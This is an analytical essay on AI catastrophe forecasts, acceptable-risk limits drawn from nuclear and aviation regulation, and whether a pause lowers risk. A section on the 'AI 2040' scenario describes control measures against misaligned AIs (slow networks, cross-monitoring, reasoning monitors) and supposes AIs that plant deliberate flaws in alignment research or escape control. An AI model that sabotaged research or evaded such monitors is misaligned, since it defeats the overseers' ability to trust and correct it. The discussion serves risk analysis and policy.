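Fitting the curves adds a smaller error. The gamma distribution that AI Impacts uses has two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points. A poor fit tends to match two points and miss the 10% or 90% answer, never the 50% one. In one case, the fitted curve turned a researcher's 90% chance within 150 years into 99.98%. These errors make little difference to the group's average, but they could badly distort a deadline based on one person's forecast.

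The estimated risk changes much less with the wording. Researchers gave a median of 5% for AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, whether or not the question added "within the next 100 years". The means were 14.4% with that phrase and 16.2% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports the same 5% median among researchers who had hardly thought about the subject, so the result is unlikely to be due to worried researchers choosing to take part.

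The median rose to 10% when the question was only about humans failing to control AI, even though that is only one way AI could cause extinction. Grace and colleagues also describe an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on whether they first saw the odds of other rare events. Still, the AI researchers' answers are better evidence of how much risk they see than of when they expect it. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question hardly changed their answers, and nobody asked the same people about the next ten years.

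### Where the curves agree

In both the LEAP and tournament forecasts, only a small part of the century's risk falls before 2031, a tenth in LEAP's rapid scenario and less in every other forecast. At least half of the risk comes after 2050. In every forecast of catastrophe, the yearly hazard is higher from 2031 to 2050 than afterwards. Only the superforecasters' forecast of extinction has a higher yearly hazard after 2050.

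People who work on AI safety could accept that hazard rates will eventually fall and still expect them to peak much sooner. The table gives the year in which each forecast reaches each of three possible limits.

| Forecast | Event | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 2050 | After 2100 | After 2100 |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
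| AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 2033 | 2050 | 2086 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 2060 | After 2100 | After 2100 |
| Safety leaders, constant hazard | Extinction or disempowerment | 2028 | 2039 | 2053 |
| Safety leaders, risk only with AGI | Extinction or disempowerment | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
| Hubinger, constant hazard | Extinction | 2027 | 2031 | 2036 |

At a 1% limit, five of the seven deadlines fall between 2027 and 2033. The exceptions are the LEAP experts' slow scenario and the superforecasters of 2022, who underestimated AI progress. The two ways of reading the safety leaders' answers give the same year if their arrival curve is log-normal. At a 10% limit, the deadlines run from 2032 to after 2100, depending on whether the danger comes with AGI or lasts for decades after it. Under the LEAP experts' forecast for rapid progress, raising the limit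 from 1% to 10% moves the deadline seventy years later.

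## How much risk is acceptable

The choice of a risk limit depends on what people value and what they expect to gain, so no forecast can determine it. Regulators of dangerous industries have made similar choices, and they usually limit the risk per year instead of the total.

### Yearly limits and total limits

A limit on acceptable risk can apply to each year (the hazard rate) or to the whole period (the cumulative risk). Multiplying the yearly chances of avoiding catastrophe, as before, converts one into the other. A yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 allows a total risk of about 1% over a century, while a total limit of 5% over a century works out at about 1 in 1,950 a year.

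*Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a LessWrong post that collects safety limits from many fields, puts the target for failure of a US bridge at about 1 in 4,300 over its 75-year life, or 1 in 320,000 a year. Globaia's *How It Could Go* converts the 2022 tournament forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 into yearly risks. The superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about 1 in 20,000, and the AI experts' 3% becomes about 1 in 2,500. For comparison, people tolerate a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 for a single existing dam, whose failure would be a local disaster.

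These conversions assume that the risk is spread evenly. When it isn't, a yearly limit and a total limit that look equivalent can give very different deadlines. The three people described earlier each expect a 20% risk over 50 years. A 5% total limit over that period corresponds to about 0.1% a year. The person with the rising hazard reaches the total limit after 30.6 years but exceeds the yearly limit after 13.8. The other two reach the total limit after 11.5 and 2.6 years but exceed the yearly limit from the first day.

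A yearly limit also ignores the risk already taken. A world that stayed exactly at the limit of 0.1% a year would have a 50% chance of catastrophe within about 700 years. Yearly limits work better for reactors, which operators can shut down if the risk rises, than for the launch of a superintelligence, because a 5% chance of catastrophe on launch day is still 5% even if the rest of the decade is safe.

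### What national security practitioners would accept

Surveys about AI risk seldom ask how much risk people would accept. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports one that did. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked 111 US national security practitioners what chance of catastrophe would be worth accepting for the economic and strategic advantages of leading in AI. The survey defined a catastrophe as AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most respondents had worked in government, with a median of ten years' service.

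The largest group, 35%, set the limit on acceptable risk below 1%. Another 26% set it at 5% or more, including 12% who would accept 20% or more. A further 24% were too uncertain to name a figure, which leaves about 15% between 1% and 5%.

Differences of this size greatly change the deadline. Suppose someone puts the risk of such a catastrophe at 10% by the end of 2050 and thinks the hazard is constant. Counting from mid-2026, a 1% limit leaves a little over two years, a 5% limit almost twelve, and a 20% limit about 52.

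Only 56 people gave both an estimate of the risk and a limit on how much risk they would accept. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% put both in the same range, and 39% put the risk in a lower range. The survey's headline figure, that 61% put the risk at or above their own limit, combines the first two groups. But people who chose the same range for both may have had a risk slightly below their limit in mind. Only the first group, about 25 of the 111 people surveyed, clearly put the risk above their limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also overstate the result when they write that most respondents think the risk "right now" exceeds their threshold, since the question was about the period to 2050.

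Respondents were much more worried about losing control of AI than about mass death. Their median probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that 33% of respondents expect this to happen, which is a different claim. Only 26% of respondents put the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more, which implies that many of them think people could lose control of AI without millions dying.

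But if losing control is the point of no return, the limit should apply to loss of control. A 33% chance of losing control within ten years is about 4% a year at a constant hazard. A 5% limit would then put the deadline about fifteen months away.

The sample limits what these results can show. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks and their recommendations. All the respondents were American, and they may be unusually interested in AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, supported the survey. Because the question mentioned the benefits of AI leadership, people in other countries might accept less risk for an advantage that would go to the United States.

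### Limits for reactors and aircraft

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took years to settle on numerical safety goals, as the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts. In 1982 the commission proposed that the chance of a large-scale core melt should normally be below 1 in 10,000 per year of a reactor's operation. It tried out that figure from 1983 but left it out of the final policy in 1986, which kept two limits on deaths:

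- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people living near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

If other accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people a year, the first limit is 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC meant its goals to guide regulation in general, not decisions about individual licences.

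*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits have to keep reducing it until the cost of further reductions would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. On the rising curve from the earlier example, the hazard would pass the lower limit after about five months, when developers would have to start reducing it, and the upper limit after 4.3 years, when they would have to stop the activity.

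For US airliners, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should be at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that would be about 1 in 114,000 for a machine that ran without a break, as many AI systems do. This is almost nine times looser than a limit of one in a million a year, though the hourly figure sounds far stricter.

Limits also apply to each plant or aircraft, not to the whole industry. If 400 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a core melt, the chance of at least one melt would be almost 4% a year. That may be tolerable for an accident the world can recover from, but a limit on extinction risk has to cover all AI systems together.

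### Russell's standard

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, argues that AI should meet limits at least as strict as these. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, he asks the companies to prove that they can cut the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he describes as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. He writes that companies instead admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three.

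*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) quotes Russell's reasoning behind the figure. If one in ten million a year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, he argues, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Those multiples imply a present risk of about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. A 25% risk over the next ten years would instead mean a hazard of 2.9% a year, which is nearly three million times his looser limit of one in 100 million.

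Russell's starting figure is a thousand times stricter than the 1 in 10,000 a year the NRC proposed for core melts. Tightening the NRC's figure by the same factors of 10 and 100 gives a limit on extinction risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. A risk of 0.1% a year would still exceed that limit by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so his conclusion that AI is too dangerous holds with either starting figure.

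Limits on the risk to one person lead to a similar result. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators set this limit at one in a million a year. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying that way equals the probability of extinction. The usual limit would therefore cap that probability at one in a million a year, even if regulators gave no extra weight to the number of deaths or to future generations.

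Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the limits on yearly probability that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Anyone who wants AI to be as safe as other industries therefore has to choose which industry and country to compare it with.

### Whether the comparison is fair

One could reply that these limits were designed for technologies with known failure rates and good substitutes. The history of nuclear regulation partly supports this. Under the NRC's policy, the risk to society from nuclear power should be comparable to or less than that of "viable competing technologies". In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee used an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. For the same amount of nuclear electricity,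 the committee proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. A strict limit was practical because a country that closed a reactor could burn coal instead.

AI may have no comparable substitute. Koessler and colleagues point out that its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry, so a regulator might have to weigh harms and benefits directly instead of copying an existing limit. Bostrom's and Jones's models weigh them this way, and can yield acceptable risks thousands of times higher than any nuclear regulator would allow. But a safer AI built later is a substitute for a dangerous one built now, so if safety is achievable, a strict limit would only delay the benefits. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* adds that humanity faces no looming threat that only superintelligence could avert.

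Estimating failure rates is a separate problem. Until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating the risk from a US reactor, and regulators relied on pessimistic assumptions, containment and distance from towns. Even after 1983, the nuclear safety goals left out sabotage, because the commission saw no basis for measuring its risk. Russell worries most about an AI that works against its developers. That would be more like sabotage than a faulty pump, so it is the kind of risk that nuclear regulators declined to quantify.

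This makes it hard to show that an AI system meets a limit, but it doesn't make a higher risk acceptable. Regulators can also require safety without setting a numerical limit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells aircraft designers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure the failure isn't catastrophic. According to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the agency began attaching probabilities to system failures in 1982 to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it. A single-failure rule for AI might forbid any system that people would lose control of if one safeguard failed.

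### What a very low limit does to the deadline

The LEAP experts' forecast for rapid progress implies a hazard near 0.2% a year. At that rate, the cumulative risk passes 1 in 100 million in under three minutes and 1 in 10,000 after 18 days. Even under slow progress, where the hazard until 2030 is about 0.018% a year, the risk passes 1 in 10,000 in less than seven months.

With limits this low, the deadline hardly depends on how the hazard changes in later years. Suppose the hazard is 0.2% a year for the next five years. With a 5% limit, the deadline is almost 26 years away if the hazard then stays the same and about seven years away if it rises tenfold, and there is no deadline if it falls to zero. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the deadline is 18 days away in all three cases.

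If the acceptable risk is very low, large changes in the estimated risk also stop mattering. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Suppose both estimates covered ten years at a constant hazard. Using the middle of each range, the change would move the deadline for a 5% limit from ten months away to more than seven years. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the deadline would move from 15 hours away to five days, which is still too short to solve alignment.

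The exception is a hazard that starts at zero. On the rising curve, the risk takes 3.8 years to reach 1 in 10,000. If the danger comes only with AGI and the conditional risk is 20%, the deadline is the date by which AGI has a 0.05% chance of arriving. For the forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance within 14 years and a 90% chance within 34, that date is 17 months away on a log-normal curve and eight months on a log-logistic one. The choice of curve made little difference to a 5% limit, but here it halves the time.

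Hardly anyone's forecast meets Russell's standard today. In 2022, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million. Spread evenly over the period, this is about 1 in 8 million a year, still twelve times Russell's looser limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation about forecasting records showed that nobody can tell whether a forecast that small is accurate. For anyone who accepts such a limit, the deadline has in effect already passed, and development should stop until someone can demonstrate that it is safe. They wouldn't need a risk curve to decide that.

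### Limits in company policies and AI rules

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies didn't appear to have set limits on the probability and severity of the harm they would accept. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had instead published capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as give substantial help with a biological weapon. Google had promised to proceed only where benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, which Koessler and colleagues call a very vague risk threshold. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by capabilities instead of probabilities.

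Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first choose the highest risk it will accept, then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold where the estimated risk would exceed that limit. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on the capability threshold, because testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Choosing the risk limit in advance would also make it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it had found was acceptable. However, the company would then have a reason to produce low estimates, so regulators might need to make their own.

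In an index based on evidence up to November 2025, the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to replace "qualitative, loosely defined criteria" with quantitative thresholds tied to risk. It advised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI to make their thresholds measurable, and DeepSeek and Alibaba to publish a basic safety framework. It credited Meta with clear thresholds, but its published findings don't mention any company that had set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

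Existential safety was again the weakest category in the July 2026 edition of the index, which covered nine companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers credited companies with provisions for loss of control but judged their measures inadequate to stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping. The reviewers include Russell and others who share his concerns, so their grades reflect a demanding standard.

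European rules also call for more precision than companies have provided. The EU's AI Act requires measures against the most serious risks to be proportionate to the severity and probability of those risks, which a regulator could enforce through numerical limits. According to the 2025 index, companies fall short of the "rigor, measurability, or transparency" that the EU's code of practice for AI envisions. But a measurable threshold doesn't necessarily limit the probability of catastrophe. A score on a test of biological knowledge, for example, doesn't by itself show how likely an attack is.

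Any numerical limit on AI risk would have to specify a period and a list of dangers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would fit the business cycle, but note that this period would miss a terrorist's weapons project that took several years. If a company sets separate limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, each has to be stricter than a single limit on all three. US regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards from rocket launches, then replaced those limits with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000.

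Companies would also have to decide whether to count the risk from their rivals. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company might excuse its own recklessness by saying its competitors will be reckless anyway. Even if every company kept to its own limit, the combined risk could be high. If nine companies each ran an independent 1% risk of catastrophe a year, their combined risk would be 8.6% a year, and the cumulative risk would pass a 5% limit in about seven months.

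## Whether extra time lowers the risk

Keeping AI within any of these limits would usually mean delaying it, and delay helps only if people use it to reduce the danger. Suppose AGI would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe whether it arrived in 2030 or in 2040. Delaying AGI by ten years would then postpone the deadline without lowering the risk.

### A forecast by arrival date

Few people have estimated how the risk depends on when AGI arrives. In 2022, a forecaster who knew of no survey on the question asked others for their estimates and published a set of their own. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those estimates.

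| AGI arrives | Chance | Risk of existential catastrophe if it does | Risk added | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% | 5.45% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% | 20.85% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 33.35% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% | 50.45% |

If AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year of the 2030s, the cumulative risk reaches 10% around the start of 2033. Metaculus more recently gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. Combined with the forecaster's 60% risk, the cumulative risk would be 15% by 2029, so it would reach 10% sooner.

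The forecaster also assumed that people would work on alignment. In 10% of futures, the forecaster thought, common-sense precautions would be enough. In another 20%, researchers would solve alignment through hard technical work, probably with help from weaker AIs. In a further 20%, they would also need governments to slow development. Without the hard technical work, only the first 10% would be safe, so the risk given AGI would be about 90%. With the forecaster's arrival dates for AGI, the deadline for a 10% limit would then be the autumn of 2030, more than two years earlier than with that work.

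In this forecast, the risk falls slowly as AGI comes later. If we date AGI to the middle of each period, moving it from 2027 to 2035 lowers the risk by five percentage points, and moving it from 2035 to 2050 lowers it by five more. Each year of delay lowers the risk by about two thirds of a point before 2035 and one third after, which is too little to justify any wait in Bostrom's model.

If every arrival date in the forecast were ten years later, the 10% date would move from the start of 2033 to the second half of 2043, but the total risk would fall only from 50.5% to about 48%. Someone who looked only at the 10% date would greatly overestimate how much the delay reduced the risk.

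The forecaster explained the slow fall in risk by considering futures in which people survive. If alignment is easy, the arrival date hardly matters. If it takes hard technical work, a later date gives researchers more time and lets the field grow, though they may spend less of that time with powerful systems to study. If it takes cooperation between governments, the forecaster wasn't sure that delay would help at all, because developers with no interest in alignment might be leading by then. But a delay might also allow more small disasters that persuade governments to act, so the forecaster guessed that it would help slightly.

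These estimates compare futures in which AGI happens to come early with futures in which it happens to come late. A delay that governments chose for safety could lower the risk more, because they would presumably also make companies use the time well.

### What a deliberate slowdown might achieve

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has estimated the risk of an AI takeover under plans that differ in how hard the world tries to prevent one. Under Plan D, which roughly describes the present, perhaps ten people inside each AI company are trying to put safety measures in place. Under Plan A, governments enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI down. According to *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, Greenblatt first put the risk at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, and has since raised the Plan A estimate to about 19%.

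The revised estimate accompanies *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project that Greenblatt co-wrote and that recommends a version of Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If the risk falls from 45% to 19% over those ten years, it falls by an average of 2.6 percentage points a year, four to eight times as much as in the 2022 forecast. The remaining risk then shrinks by about 8% a year, which is fast enough that the best choice in Bostrom's model is to wait more than eight years.

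Time accounts for only part of the difference. A government that enforces Plan A also makes companies adopt precautions they would otherwise skip, and some of these are available today. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* cites Buck Shlegeris's view that about 40 known measures, none especially hard, would probably remove much of the problem, but that companies lack the time or willingness to adopt most of them. It also cites ratings by SaferAI, in which Anthropic has the highest overall score, 35%. A company that adopted every best practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%.

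If Shlegeris is right, companies could cut the risk considerably without any new research, and ten more years of the present effort would achieve much less than ten years of Plan A. The post's author, who runs a think tank that lobbies policymakers, admits to having a stake in the conclusion. Greenblatt's revision is a better reason for caution about the numbers, since it nearly tripled the risk remaining under the best plan. Even so, both of his estimates imply that a well-run slowdown would remove more than half the takeover risk.

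### Why the last years may be worth the most

*AI 2040* proposes pausing AI only after it has advanced beyond its present level. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who helped write the scenario, describes a push in the early 2030s to train more capable systems under joint supervision. In the mid-2030s, the two governments pause development once AIs are about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Billions of copies then work on alignment and other problems, and in the scenario they solve alignment around 2040.

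Researchers would have advanced systems to study, as they would in the pause that Bostrom recommends once AGI is possible. They would also have far more help. A billion AIs working for ten years would do ten billion researcher-years of work, which would take a thousand human researchers ten million years.

The work is useful only if people can trust it. An AI that wanted to escape human control might produce alignment research that looked sound and contained a deliberate flaw. Some sceptics think any AI capable of doing the hard parts of alignment would already be too dangerous to use. The scenario's answer is control, meaning precautions that should keep people safe even if the AIs are misaligned:

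- The AIs run in guarded data centres whose network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades.
- AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to people.
- Humans, and AIs acting the part of misaligned ones, constantly try to break the security.
- Monitors read the AIs' written reasoning, which developers have no competitive reason to make unreadable.

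Astral Codex Ten accepts that these precautions would fail against a superintelligence. They therefore have to work only until the AIs' early work has made later versions trustworthy enough to do the rest. If the sceptics are right that there is no period when AIs can do this early work and the precautions still hold, the most valuable years in the plan are also the most dangerous.

Readers who think alignment is much harder want a longer delay and would use it differently. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040*, one such reader suggested that people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. This reader would spend the extra time making humans more intelligent, and leave the decision about superintelligence to those smarter humans. One of the scenario's authors replied that raising most people's intelligence within 30 years was almost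 impossible, and that smarter people might build superintelligence faster. The reader answered that most of the smarter people would probably want to stop anyone who tried.

The two sides would value ten extra years very differently depending on when those years came. Someone who expects AIs to do most of the alignment work should want the extra time once AIs are powerful, and would see little use in decades without them. Someone who thinks only wiser humans can solve alignment should want those decades before powerful AIs exist, and would see a pause after that point as a risk with little benefit.

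### What other dangers add while people wait

A 2022 analysis weighs the benefit of more alignment research against the other dangers that build up during a delay. Its author guessed that superintelligence built immediately would carry a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower that risk by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years.

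For the other dangers, the analysis uses Toby Ord's estimates. He puts the risk per century at about 1 in 10,000 for natural hazards and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Adding natural pandemics brings the total to about 0.003% a year, so a year of research removes about 300 times as much risk as a year of waiting adds.

Technologies that people haven't yet developed are a larger danger. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other risks of human origin combine to about 8% over the century. If that risk is spread evenly, all the non-AI dangers together add about 0.09% a year. Waiting fifty years would then carry a risk of about 4.5%, compared with 50% for launching immediately. Even if research lowered the AI risk by only a third of a percentage point a year, the slower rate from the other 2022 forecast, it would remove several times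 as much risk as waiting added.

The order in which technologies arrive also affects the risk. An aligned superintelligence that arrives first could protect people from engineered diseases and dangerous nanotechnology. If it arrives last, people have to survive each of those and then survive AI. The author prefers to delay all the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, which would give researchers more time without worsening the order. That requires far more cooperation than delaying AI alone.

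Ord's figures may also be too low for a world that already has capable AI. If existing models help people design diseases, the yearly risk from engineered pandemics is higher than when he made the estimates, and a pause on new models wouldn't remove the ones in use. Astral Codex Ten suggests that further waiting would start to do more harm than good in decades, not centuries.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a pause at a dangerous level of technology only prolongs the danger unless people use it to make that level safer. The pause in *AI 2040* comes at a dangerous level, with billions of AIs that might want to escape. If the chance of an escape that ends in catastrophe were 0.5% a year, the risk over ten years would be almost 5%.

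By Greenblatt's estimates, waiting can be worthwhile even with a risk of that size. Suppose his 19% counts only the takeover risk that remains at the end of the ten years. The chance of avoiding a takeover then rises from 55% to 81%, and waiting is worthwhile as long as the combined risk from all causes during those years is below about 3.8% a year, roughly 40 times the yearly risk from Ord's estimates.

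### How a pause can make things worse

A treaty that collapses could leave the world in more danger than if nobody had signed it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* notes that *AI 2040* halts software progress around 2030 but lets companies keep building computers. Total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly design better AIs, about five times as fast.

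A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so an explosion after a collapse in 2033 would go 25 times as fast. After a collapse in 2040, it would go about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. People would have no time to notice a problem and respond to it.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposal to make the build-up reversible. Each country would hold switches that could disable the other's new computers. Countries could also put new data centres on foreign soil, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without bloodshed. This would remove the spare computing power if the switches still worked when a government decided to break the treaty, but that government would have good reason to disable them first.

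History gives mixed evidence about how long such a treaty would last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the main treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons held for decades before both countries let them lapse, but that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Suppose an AI treaty has a 10% chance of collapsing in each of ten years. If the risk is 19% when it lasts and returns to 45% when it collapses, the overall risk is about 36%. With a 3% yearly chance of collapse, the overall risk is about 26%.

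Suppose that a collapse sets off a faster race and raises the risk to 60%. With the 10% yearly chance of collapse, the overall risk becomes about 46%, slightly worse than with no treaty. With the 3% chance, it is about 30%, still a large improvement. Whether a pause lowers the risk despite the spare computing power therefore depends mostly on how durable the agreement is.

Even if nobody openly breaks the treaty, two other things limit how long the delay can last. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Training also gets cheaper every year, and once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous system, inspectors can no longer be sure that nobody is doing it. Both are reasons to prefer a delay of one or two decades to one of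 fifty years.

Several readers of *AI 2040* thought even that much time could be cut short. One argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted laws against sharing such methods. One of the scenario's authors answered that these laws would also make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI was safe. Another reader estimated that about 90% of progress in AI methods depends on large amounts of computing power, which would make such a discovery less likely.

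A company that pauses alone can increase the overall risk by making it more likely that a less careful rival builds AGI first. Suppose a careful company has a 60% chance of being first, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it is and 40% if a careless rival is. The overall risk is 28%. A year's pause lowers the careful company's risk to 15% but cuts its chance of being first to 30%, so the overall risk rises to 32.5%. If every company paused for the year, the overall risk would fall even if the careless ones improved only slightly.

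Waiting can also make a joint pause harder to arrange. While only a few companies and countries are at the frontier, negotiators know whom they have to persuade. As computers become cheaper, more organisations can afford to build dangerous systems, and some won't be able to pay for much safety work.

### Whether years are the right unit

Research can speed up while wars, elections and treaty negotiations continue at their usual pace. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

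According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

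Faster progress could shorten a deadline considerably. If a planner expected dangerous capabilities after ten years at the old pace, those capabilities would arrive in five years at double the pace, about nine years at 1.1 times the pace, and about three and a half years at 2.9 times.

Researchers themselves have probably sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

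1. Capabilities improve through better methods and through more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so two to three times the output needs four to nine times the labour.
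3. Researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Cotra compares the result to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. But Cotra's estimate is sensitive to the second step, where she assumes that labour counts for half of the result. If it counted for two thirds, making discoveries two and a half times as fast would take about four times the labour instead of about six. Cotra also calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

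By the same reasoning, if alignment researchers worked ten times as fast with no extra computing power, they would at first make discoveries about 3.2 times as fast, a larger gain than the doubling of capabilities. If they get that much help, faster AI progress need not leave them worse off. In the earlier example, where a solution arrives at a rate of 5% a year and a catastrophe at 2%, doubling both rates leaves the chance that the solution comes first at 71%, while doubling only the catastrophe rate cuts it to 56%.

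Alignment research may not get the same help from AI. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where an AI can try many approaches and keep the one that scores best. Nobody can score a proposal for aligning a superintelligence that way, because the superintelligence doesn't exist yet and a failed test could be fatal. AI probably speeds up the parts of alignment that resemble ordinary engineering, such as running experiments on current models, more than it speeds up judging whether a method will keep working.

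Faster progress also makes warnings go out of date sooner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. If Anthropic were working at twice its old pace, it would have made progress in that time that once took more than seven months.

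If AI speeds up alignment work, waiting becomes safer. The 2022 analysis allowed 50 years to solve alignment, during which other dangers would add a risk of about 4.5%. If AI made all of that research ten times as fast, it would take five years, and the other dangers would add less than 0.5%. A treaty would also have to last only a tenth as long.

Some of the work can't speed up as much as research can. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* argues that AI will accelerate technical research but won't by default accelerate agreement between people, since policymakers need repeated conversations before they change their minds. Suppose a solution takes six years of research and four years of negotiation and installation, and the deadline is ten years away. If AI makes the research ten times as fast but halves the time to the deadline, the solution takes 4.6 years and is ready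 about five months before the new five-year deadline. If the work were instead five years of research and five of negotiation and installation, the solution would take 5.5 years and come six months too late.
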